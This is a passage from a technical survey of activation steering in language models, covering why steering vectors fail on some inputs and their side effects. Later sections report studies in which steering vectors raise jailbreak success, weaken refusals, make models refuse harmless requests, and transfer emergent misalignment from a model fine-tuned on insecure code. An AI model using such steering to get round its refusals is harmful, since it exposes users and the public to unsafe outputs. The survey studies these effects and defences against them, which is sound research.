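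Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A, others when it was B, and many worked better when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that each letter and word was the desired answer equally often. Balancing keeps a general preference for A or B out of the vector, but the vector can still affect the model differently depending on which letter is the desired answer. For example, a vector with a slope of 2 when the answer is A and −1 when it is B has an average slope of 0.5 across balanced examples. Even after Tan and colleagues accounted for these biases, much of the variation in many datasets remained unexplained.

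They also tested the same vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between datasets' steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts therefore usually still worked, though less well on average. Vectors tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is a drawback for operators, who often want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

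Datasets that were easier to steer on one of the two models tended to be easier on the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. Results were less consistent in a wider test of three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The methods were DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which transfer activations from worked examples to a new prompt. The test shows that success on a few models may not carry over to others, but it does not measure how often ordinary steering vectors fail, because none of the three is the difference-of-means method.

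### Predicting reliability from the examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the activations used to build a steering vector for signs that the vector would be unreliable. He used the same Llama 2 model and 36 datasets from the same collection, and compared seven prompt types, which differed in whether the text contained the answer, an instruction or five worked examples.

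All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun counts an input as anti-steerable if its score at strength 1 is lower than without steering. This can give a different result from using the slope of score against strength. For example, an input with scores of −2, 1 and 0.5 at strengths −1, 0 and 1 has a slope of 1.25, but steering at strength 1 lowers its score by 0.5.

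Two measurements predicted which datasets steering would work well on. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference of each example pair. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If two pairs both have a difference of (2, 0), the steering vector is (2, 0) and the agreement is 1. If their differences are (2, 2) and (2, −2), the steering vector is still (2, 0), but the agreement is only 0.71.

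The second measurement is separability, which is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering vector:

d′ = distance between the two means / typical standard deviation within a group

With means of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and a lot of overlap. Datasets with high agreement or high separability had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

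Closer agreement between the differences doesn't necessarily improve the vector, however. When the prompts contained an instruction and no answer, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs gave a stable vector in most datasets, but these vectors were no more reliable than the others. The same instruction probably adds a similar difference to every pair, whether or not that difference captures the behaviour being tested. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours than for comparing ways of writing the examples.

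A vector with high separability can also steer in the wrong direction. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that separate positive from negative examples very well but consistently suppress the concept they should promote, across inputs and not only on a minority of them. Reversing the vector's sign may fix this, but the operator first has to test its effect and notice the problem.

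Another of Braun's results suggests that an input that is anti-steerable with one vector may respond well to another vector for the same behaviour. Vectors from different prompt types pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer with each vector, but which inputs were easy to steer varied much more, and some of the correlations across inputs were negative.

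### Overlapping concepts

Braun concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours, because the model doesn't represent them along one consistent direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation, which assumes that each concept has a fixed direction but that these directions overlap. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Steering towards one concept then also changes others.

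For each input, their theory defines an ideal change from the current output to a fluent one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector averages over many examples, so it usually has a part perpendicular to this ideal change. That part can strengthen the target concept or a competing one. For example, if the ideal change is (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) are equally close to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. But if the target concept's direction has a positive second coordinate and a competing concept's has a negative one, the first vector works better.

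Gao and colleagues prove that one can determine from the ideal change how large the perpendicular part is, but not whether it helps. For example, the change (1, 0) could be the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), but one can't tell from the sum which of the two is the target concept. Their experiments with 100 concepts and several models and steering methods fit this account, and are evidence against the idea that a vector closer to the right direction always works better.

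This explanation fits failures on individual inputs well, but it is hard to use in advance because the ideal change depends on a successful output that the operator doesn't yet have. The proof doesn't rule out every method of predicting failures. SteerBoost, the predictor in the previous section, gets useful information from the activations at the first few steered tokens.

### Confounded examples

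Unintended differences between the positive and negative examples, such as the length difference mentioned earlier, can also make a vector fail. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests this with ten concepts. One set of examples had a natural mix of topics. In a second set of the same size, about 90% came from one group of related topics.

| Method | Score with skewed topics | Cosine similarity to the topic direction |
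|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Mean difference without the known topic direction | 0.583 | – |
| Automatic removal of shared variation | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The mean-difference vector, computed here by subtracting an overall average from the concept's average, scored 0.565 when the examples had a natural mix of topics. Skewing the topics nearly halved the score, and removing the topic direction restored it. A shortage of examples can't explain the drop, because the two sets were the same size and removing a single direction was enough to undo it.

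Labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradictory pairs, nearly all the correct answers were "contradiction" and nearly all the errors were "entailment". A vector built by contrasting successes with failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one label. One such vector reduced accuracy to 44.2% on pairs where "entailment" was the correct answer, as a general push towards "contradiction" would.

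These experiments show that a confound is enough to ruin a steering vector, and an operator can often check for one before deployment. But a simple imbalance can't fully explain anti-steerable inputs, since Tan and colleagues still found many after balancing the letters and words.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a behaviour has only one effective vector. For a small strength α, a vector v changes the logits for input x by about

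α · J(x) · v

where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each number in the activation influences each logit. If J(x) · n = 0 for some direction n, then v and v + n have the same effect. For instance, if only the first of two numbers influences the output, (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equivalent. Observing the model's behaviour then can't reveal which of them is the "real" direction.

Researchers tested five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 changed the trait scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they consider a difference negligible. In the most extreme comparison, two construction methods produced sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the scores differed by only 0.19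 standard deviations.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematical argument. If the original vector is much longer than 1, adding a vector of length 1 barely changes it. The comparison of construction methods also measures the two vectors only against each other, so it would count two vectors that have no effect as equivalent.

Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a vector is the model's own representation of politeness or truthfulness. It doesn't by itself explain why inputs respond differently, because two fully equivalent vectors would fail on the same inputs. But J(x) varies with the input, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect and fail on different inputs, as the vectors from Braun's prompt types did.

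### Where the activations come from

Steering success also depends on the text and token position from which the activations are taken. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only this source and kept the steering procedure the same. They steered three models to mention a concept such as coffee, adopt a style such as heavy emoji use, refuse requests, or write nonsense. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and was readable. The table gives success rates as percentages.

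| Source text | Activation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 33.6 | 50.6 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| Prompt only | Average of all tokens | 16.4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 33.3 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 6.0 | 21.0 | 47.3 | 24.8 |
| Prompt and answer | Average of all tokens | 23.1 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 42.6 |
| Answer only | Last token | 7.8 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 21.6 |
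| Answer only | Average of all tokens | 11.9 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 19.8 |

The answer-only texts produced the weakest vectors even though they show the target behaviour plainly. Examples of the behaviour are therefore not enough on their own, and it also matters where the program reads the activations. Ye and colleagues argue that the best vectors come from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. A prompt with an instruction and three worked examples that stopped just before the target word did best on all three models.

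Another proposed method, tail subtraction, subtracts the activation that the same unfinished ending produces without the instruction and examples. This removes information about the question and general sentence continuation. The resulting vectors beat both ordinary contrastive vectors and vectors from positive examples alone.

Tan and colleagues read the activations at the answer letter, when the choice was already in the text, so a better source of activations might have given better results. But three of Braun's prompt types left out the answer and used the last prompt token, and they weren't clearly better. That could be because Ye and colleagues scored free text at the best layer and strength they found, while Braun scored multiple-choice answers at a fixed layer and strength. A higher success rate also doesn't show whether fewer inputs move the wrong way.

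### Sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute many failures to a small part of the steering vector. They measure the loss as −log p(target token), where the target is a first word signalling the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They calculate the curvature of this loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector changes. In "sharp" directions, where the curvature is greatest, a small change to the vector can have a large and uneven effect.

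Their correction takes three steps:

1. Estimate the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer on an A6000 GPU.
2. Calculate the part of the steering vector that lies along them.
3. Subtract that part and steer with the rest.

The sharp part accounts for only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing a part that accounts for 5% leaves a vector with 97.5% of the original length (√0.95) and a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the original. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, steering with the sharp part alone gave the wrong result on 53 to 100% of inputs. The corrected vector beat the original in all 25 free-text comparisons, so a small part of a vector can still strongly affect its results.

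But the original and corrected vectors gave almost the same results for the first token, so curvature is a doubtful explanation for anti-steerable inputs in multiple-choice tests, which measure only one token. As the paper defines it, the anti-steering rate counts every input on which the steered model prefers the undesired word, even if steering weakened that preference. An input can therefore count as a failure without having a negative slope.

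The original vectors may also have been a weak baseline. Azizi and colleagues built each one from 20 pairs, whereas Braun found that most of his datasets needed about 150 for a stable vector. On three of the four tasks, the original vector had the wrong sign at most layers. A useful test would measure how much the correction helps a vector that already works well.

### Checking that the effect belongs to the labelled behaviour

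An effect in the right direction doesn't prove that a steering vector captures the intended behaviour, since any strong disturbance can change a model's answers. Researchers usually control for this by comparing the vector with a random one of the same length. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue that vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they adjust the strength of every vector until it changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount (a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11).

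The main test used a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The vector's average effect on the logit difference was 4.23. The test compared it with 320 vectors of each of three types: random directions, random directions within the eight main directions of variation in the activations, and vectors made from the same pairs as the sycophancy vector but with the positive and negative labels randomly swapped.

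| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls above 4.23 | Controls with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Swapped labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The vector's average effect passed the first two comparisons but failed the third, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a limit of 0.01. The swapped-label controls are hard to beat because many still resemble the real vector. If every pair had the same difference, each set of swaps would give the original vector, its exact opposite, or zero, so even a perfectly consistent behaviour would fail this comparison. All four controls with a larger effect had cosine similarities above 0.8 to the real vector, so their larger effects are not good evidence that the real vector's effect is unspecific.

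SteerCheck also covers the inputs that respond worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so at least seven inputs moved clearly in the wrong direction. This result didn't beat any of the three types of control. Luo and colleagues don't know how often this part of the test would miss a real effect, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence that the vector is specific rather than proof that it isn't.

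A revised control swapped exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, which cancels any difference that all the pairs share. A vector that switches English text to French passed every part of the test on both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector that makes text less toxic passed only on DeepSeek. All three results failed a stricter analysis that allowed the odds of a swap to deviate from even by 10%.

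The results were also mixed outside the original test data. On independent questions, the shift in scores carried over only for Qwen, and no selected vector reliably improved accuracy. Human raters found evidence that steering corrected factual errors in DeepSeek's free text, but found no such evidence for Qwen. A single successful control is therefore weak evidence that a vector controls one named behaviour.

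### From chat to agents

Developers mostly build and adjust steering vectors in chat, but models increasingly work as agents that reason, call tools and read the results over several turns. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) presented the same requests to models both as ordinary chat messages and as agent tasks with a tool. Pinto reprocessed the whole transcript at every turn, so stored activations from earlier steering could not affect the results.

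In three models running as agents, the vector's direction was still present in the later layers at 83 to 116% of its chat level, but its effect on behaviour varied much more. A vector that makes models refuse harmless requests had at least 3.68 times its chat effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent, but only about 0.06 times in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent. A sycophancy vector had 0.78 times its chat effect in the Qwen agent, with an uncertainty range that included no change.

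A single ratio between how often a behaviour appears in an agent and in chat is not enough to correct the strength, because the ratio can change with strength. Suppose that half of the answers show the behaviour at strength 4 in chat and at strength 3 in an agent, and that the curves of frequency against strength have the same S shape. The agent might then show the behaviour 2.3 times as often as the chat model at strength 2, but only 1.1 times as often at strength 6. Pinto found that the measured ratio changed with strength in most of the cases he analysed. The strength needed for half the effect also moved in one direction on Llama and in the opposite direction on all the other models.

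Differences in activation size don't explain this pattern. The activations were 9 to 14% smaller in the agent setting in all five cases, which should have shifted every model the same way. Pinto also registered a prediction for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 before measuring it, and the prediction had the wrong sign. For now, operators have to test several steering strengths in the agent itself.

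Building the vector specifically for agents may help. Yap (2026) steered agent traits in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 over 1,800 runs, and a vector for autonomy had an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. Even with this large effect, a random steered run would still score below a random unsteered one about 24% of the time if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Agents often choose among more than two actions, but much of the research on steering tool use tests only two options, such as calling a tool or not. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports that this simplification fails when there are more options. A vector that moves a model away from one tool may not lead it to the right one.

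### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest sets of input-level measurements come from older Llama and Qwen models. Larger models may respond differently. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes went off topic because of steering and then returned to the task while the steering was still active. This happened in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for smaller models. Disabling 26 internal features linked to these recoveries reduced them by 25%, so the model's own processing can partly counteract a steering vector.

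Training a model for long reasoning can also change how it responds to steering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested steering on 470 questions about 11 kinds of cognitive bias. A direction that controlled an instruction-trained model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason. An operator who replaces a model with its reasoning version should therefore test the vector again, even if the architecture is the same.

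Multiple-choice tests precisely measure a steering vector's effect on one token, but a change in that token's logit may not change the answer, and a short answer can't show whether a longer text would become incoherent. Free-text tests such as ASTEER measure the output users see, but their results depend on the judge and on the range of steering strengths tested. The failure rates from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

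The finding that inputs respond very differently to steering appears in several models and with several kinds of vector, so it is much better supported than any particular failure rate. To estimate the failure rate for a planned use, an operator has to compare steered and unsteered answers on inputs like those the system will receive. Even if steering moves the answer the wrong way on none of 100 such inputs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

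## Side effects on ability and safety

Even if a steering vector moves every input in the intended direction, it usually changes other behaviours. For example, it may lower the model's scores on exam questions or make the model more willing to help with a harmful request. Several studies have measured these side effects, and two from 2026 tried to remove or predict them.

### Why one vector changes several behaviours

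Side effects arise partly because concept directions overlap, as described in the previous section, and partly because the program adds the same vector at every token. A vector for a friendly tone therefore also shifts the activations when the model is doing arithmetic or deciding whether to refuse a request.

Refusal is the best-studied case. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. Adding this direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Researchers compute the direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones.

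Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe refusal as a threshold on a score. The score is the dot product w · h of a refusal direction w and the activation h, and steering changes it to

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and the model refuses whenever the score is above 1. The dot product of the steering vector v = (2, −2) and w is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so each unit of steering strength lowers the score by 0.4. The table shows a harmful request with an initial score of 1.4 and a harmless one that starts at 0.8.

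| Strength | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8, refuses | 1.2, refuses |
| 0 | 1.4, refuses | 0.8, answers |
| 0.5 | 1.2, refuses | 0.6, answers |
| 2 | 0.6, answers | 0.0, answers |

Steering one way makes the model answer a harmful request, and steering the other way makes it refuse a harmless one. The two directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.14), but even a small overlap can matter if the vector is long or the strength is high. This is a simplified picture, because real refusals depend on several layers and probably on more than one direction.

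### How many behaviours change

*SteeringSafety* (2025) extended safety tests of steering beyond refusal to nine other areas. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours, from empathy to the quality of code explanations. They steered 47 to 52 of these behaviours, one at a time, in two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A judge model then scored all 67 in every answer, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

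Ong and colleagues found a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. They had limited the steering strength to keep the text fluent, so over-steering doesn't explain these results.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation, in which many vectors make answers either terser or more elaborate, with more examples, explanations and suggestions. But removing this pattern leaves about half of the side effects largely unchanged.

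Side effects can also be asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had opposite effects like these. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

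### Loss of general ability

Ding and colleagues measured how steering towards eight behaviours affected performance on unrelated tests. The table shows the average change in accuracy for Llama 2, in percentage points. RACE tests reading comprehension, MMLU contains exam questions and OpenBookQA covers elementary science.

| Model | Source of the vector | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
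| 7B | Difference of means | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| 7B | Probe | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| 7B | Main direction of variation | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 |
| 13B | Difference of means | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| 13B | Probe | −3.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 |
| 13B | Main direction of variation | −4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 |

Difference-of-means vectors did almost no harm here. The vector that harmed the 7B model most also failed on the hallucination task, lowering the average probability of the desired answer from 0.59 to 0.36. Ding and colleagues chose each steering strength for the best control of the target behaviour, without considering general ability, so weaker steering might have preserved more of that ability.

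### Effects on harmful requests

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited difference-of-means vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen2.5, a Llama 2 and a Gemma. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and none was designed to affect refusal. Li and colleagues applied the vectors at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and tested the models on requests from JailbreakBench, a safety test. They presented the harmful requests both plainly and with two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

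The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Depending on the vector, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Changes were usually below 15 points for plain requests and often above 30 when steering was combined with a jailbreak. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when a jailbreak was added.

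A vector's effect was hard to predict from its name. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made unsafe answers more common, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less common.

#### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. For one of the jailbreaks, its correlation with the change in attack success per unit of strength was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the models less safe. The smallest Qwen model showed no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.15.

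These correlations are strong, but the reported p-values suggest that each is based on only about nine vectors. Li and colleagues also chose this jailbreak for the main analysis because it showed the clearest pattern.

The same overlap changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A vector aligned with refusal sharply increased these refusals, and one that pointed the other way reduced them.

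To test whether the overlap causes the harm, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector. With a refusal direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · r) r

This correction changes the vector (2, −2) in the example above to (2.24, −1.68), whose dot product with the refusal direction is zero. In the six models, the correction reduced the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25%. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts the damage well but accounts for only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that other directions also control refusal, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

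Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that greater similarity to the refusal direction was not associated with stricter refusal across about 50 vectors per model. The correlations were between −0.22 and −0.11, and the uncertainty ranges excluded a moderate positive relationship. The studies measured different things, since Ong and colleagues scored refusals of borderline requests without jailbreaks. Still, a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

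### Vectors with harmless purposes

Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that a developer might use to improve a product. One made models more compliant, and the other made them write answers in JSON, a structured data format. Both came from harmless examples. The next table compares each vector's intended effect with the share of 400 harmful HarmBench requests that received harmful answers without a jailbreak.

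| Model and vector | Intended effect | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | Refusals of harmless requests: 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Valid JSON: 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% |

Steering Llama 3 towards compliance prevented two unnecessary refusals in 100 but allowed harmful answers to more than a third of the dangerous requests. This is partly to be expected, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with the sign reversed. The JSON result is better evidence of an unintended effect, since the format of an answer is unrelated to its safety.

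Both vectors also made automated jailbreaks more effective. One method succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector. With two other methods, each tested on 50 requests, the JSON vector raised the success rate by only 4 and 6 percentage points, or two and three extra harmful answers.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to the first few tokens of an answer, where steering changed the model's predictions the most. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse. If steering makes it start with an agreeable phrase or an opening bracket, the rest of the answer tends to follow from that start. This is consistent with steering acting on every token, including the few that determine whether the model refuses.

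They also found that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests into the region of harmless ones on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations. This is weaker evidence because t-SNE distorts distances. In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts in the examples used to build the vector reduced the safety loss.

### Misbehaviour copied from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can transfer the effect to a model without this training. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, ran both versions on the same 6,000 coding prompts and averaged the difference in their activations. They then added this average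 difference to the original model's activations at several layers.

The table gives the percentage of answers to the StrongREJECT safety test that were both harmful and coherent, for four of the six models.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

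In all six models, steering did more harm than the fine-tuning that supplied the vector. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice had a similar effect on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

In a separate test on the same Qwen model, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5. By then, the model's average coherence score had dropped from 94 to 4 out of 100, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Researchers who don't measure coherence could mistake this collapse for an improvement in safety.

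These results don't show that ordinary steering vectors cause broad misbehaviour. The harmful vectors came from models deliberately trained on bad examples, and vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect. The tests mostly measured compliance with harmful requests, whereas the original research on emergent misalignment studied bad behaviour in answers to open-ended questions. Still, the results are a good reason for operators to check where a vector came from before using it.

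### Removing the harmful component

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. Their method subtracts one direction from the vector, as in the audit, but learns this direction instead of using the standard refusal direction. The training has three requirements:

1. On harmful requests, words that signal a refusal should be at least as likely as in the unsteered model.
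2. On prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, the output should stay close to that of the original steering vector.
3. On harmless requests, refusals should not become more likely.

The first requirement is the goal and the other two are limits. The program raises the penalty for breaking a limit while the vector breaks it and lowers the penalty once the vector complies. This training leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and the corrected vector is as fast to use as the original.

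Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows average attack success at steering strength 1 across plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which the training had not included. The last column shows the share of the original steering effect that remained, averaged over strengths −1 and 1.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Effect kept |
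|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Removing the learned direction worked much better than removing the refusal direction. It made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering and nearly restored Llama's original safety. For Llama's worst combination of behaviour and jailbreak, attack success fell from 51.2% to 8.3%, compared with 4.7% in the worst unsteered case. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost the most steering effect, keeping about 75% when steered towards the behaviours. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals were at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered level.

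The results on Qwen suggest that the method does more than remove the harmful part of the vector. Removing only that part should return the models to their original level of safety, but they became safer than that. The training goal explains this, since it rewards extra refusals of harmful requests as long as the vector stays within the two limits.

The separation is also less clean than the main results suggest. For one Llama vector, training without the two limits increased unnecessary refusals by 50 percentage points and reversed the intended steering effect. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part as separable but tightly entangled with the rest. They also chose the three behaviours for being the easiest to steer, so the method may work less well for others. Conditional and null-space methods instead leave the vector as it is and restrict where it acts.

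### Predicting side effects before steering

The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues repairs nothing. A vector keeps its full steering effect and all its side effects, but the operator gets a warning about what to test. The method uses only ordinary, unsteered text:

1. Collect about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers and have a judge model score all 67 behaviours in each.
2. Train a probe for every behaviour on the activations at a later layer.
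3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering will take place.
4. For a steering vector v and a behaviour with probe r, calculate (W v) · r. A positive result predicts that steering will strengthen the behaviour, and a negative result that it will weaken it.

The matrix matters because later layers change the direction of the shift. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the probe for refusal is (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, which suggests no side effect. If the later layers turn v into (0.8, −0.6), the dot product becomes −0.6, and the method predicts fewer refusals.

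Ong and colleagues checked whether the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest went in the predicted direction under real steering. The predicted direction was correct for 68% of these effects on the smaller Gemma, 78% on the larger one and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction was correct for 50 to 58%.

The new method's advantage over cosine similarity is less certain. Its accuracy on the same task was only 1 to 4 points higher, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, it ranked the side effects of new vectors better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. It can also make predictions for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

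The method is poor at finding the largest side effects. Its top 10% of predictions contained only about a fifth of them, and it did worse than a simple list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most. All the scores depend on a judge model. Its rankings agreed closely with those of a second judge, but met the study's standard for agreement with a human rater on only four of 15 behaviours. The forecasts can help an operator choose which behaviours to test first, but the tests are still necessary.

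### Stress tests at a fixed strength

FaithSteer-BENCH, the fixed-strength benchmark from Ding and colleagues, sets a pass mark for each of its three criteria:

- **Control:** on ordinary inputs, the average probability of the desired answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. There are also limits on accuracy and variance.
- **Ability:** accuracy on unrelated tests may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
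- **Robustness:** the probability of the desired answer must stay at 80% or more of its ordinary level in the worst stress test.

The stress tests include adding a role description, changing the answer format and encoding the question so that the model has to decode it first.

Ding and colleagues evaluated two kinds of vector on four models for the refusal task. All eight combinations improved on the unsteered model under ordinary conditions, but only one passed the robustness test, four passed the ability test, and none passed the control test. The next table shows the average probability of the desired answer. Among the stress tests, encoded questions gave the worst result in every case.

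| Model | Vector | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, encoded question | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Difference of means | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | Probe | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B | Difference of means | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B | Probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Difference of means | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
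| Qwen2.5 7B | Probe | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | Difference of means | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | Probe | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 72% |

The single pass means little because all eight scores on encoded questions are close to 0.5, the level of random guessing between two answers. The difference-of-means vector on Gemma passed because its score started at only 0.58 and had less room to fall. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the test measures decoding ability more than the reliability of steering.

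The role and format changes are more realistic. On the refusal task, every combination kept at least 92% of its score under both. However, this percentage can make steering look more robust than it is, because it includes the score the model would have had without steering. In the hallucination example from the first section, the steered model kept 86% of its score when a role description was added to the prompt. That is enough to pass, but its lead over the original unsteered level fell from 0.19 to 0.08. A better measure would compare steered and unsteered answers to the same altered prompts.

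## Adapting the intervention to each input

A fixed steering vector changes every activation by the same amount, including those of requests that need no steering. The usual repair is to make the change depend on the activation h:

steered activation = h + g(h) · α(h) · v(h)

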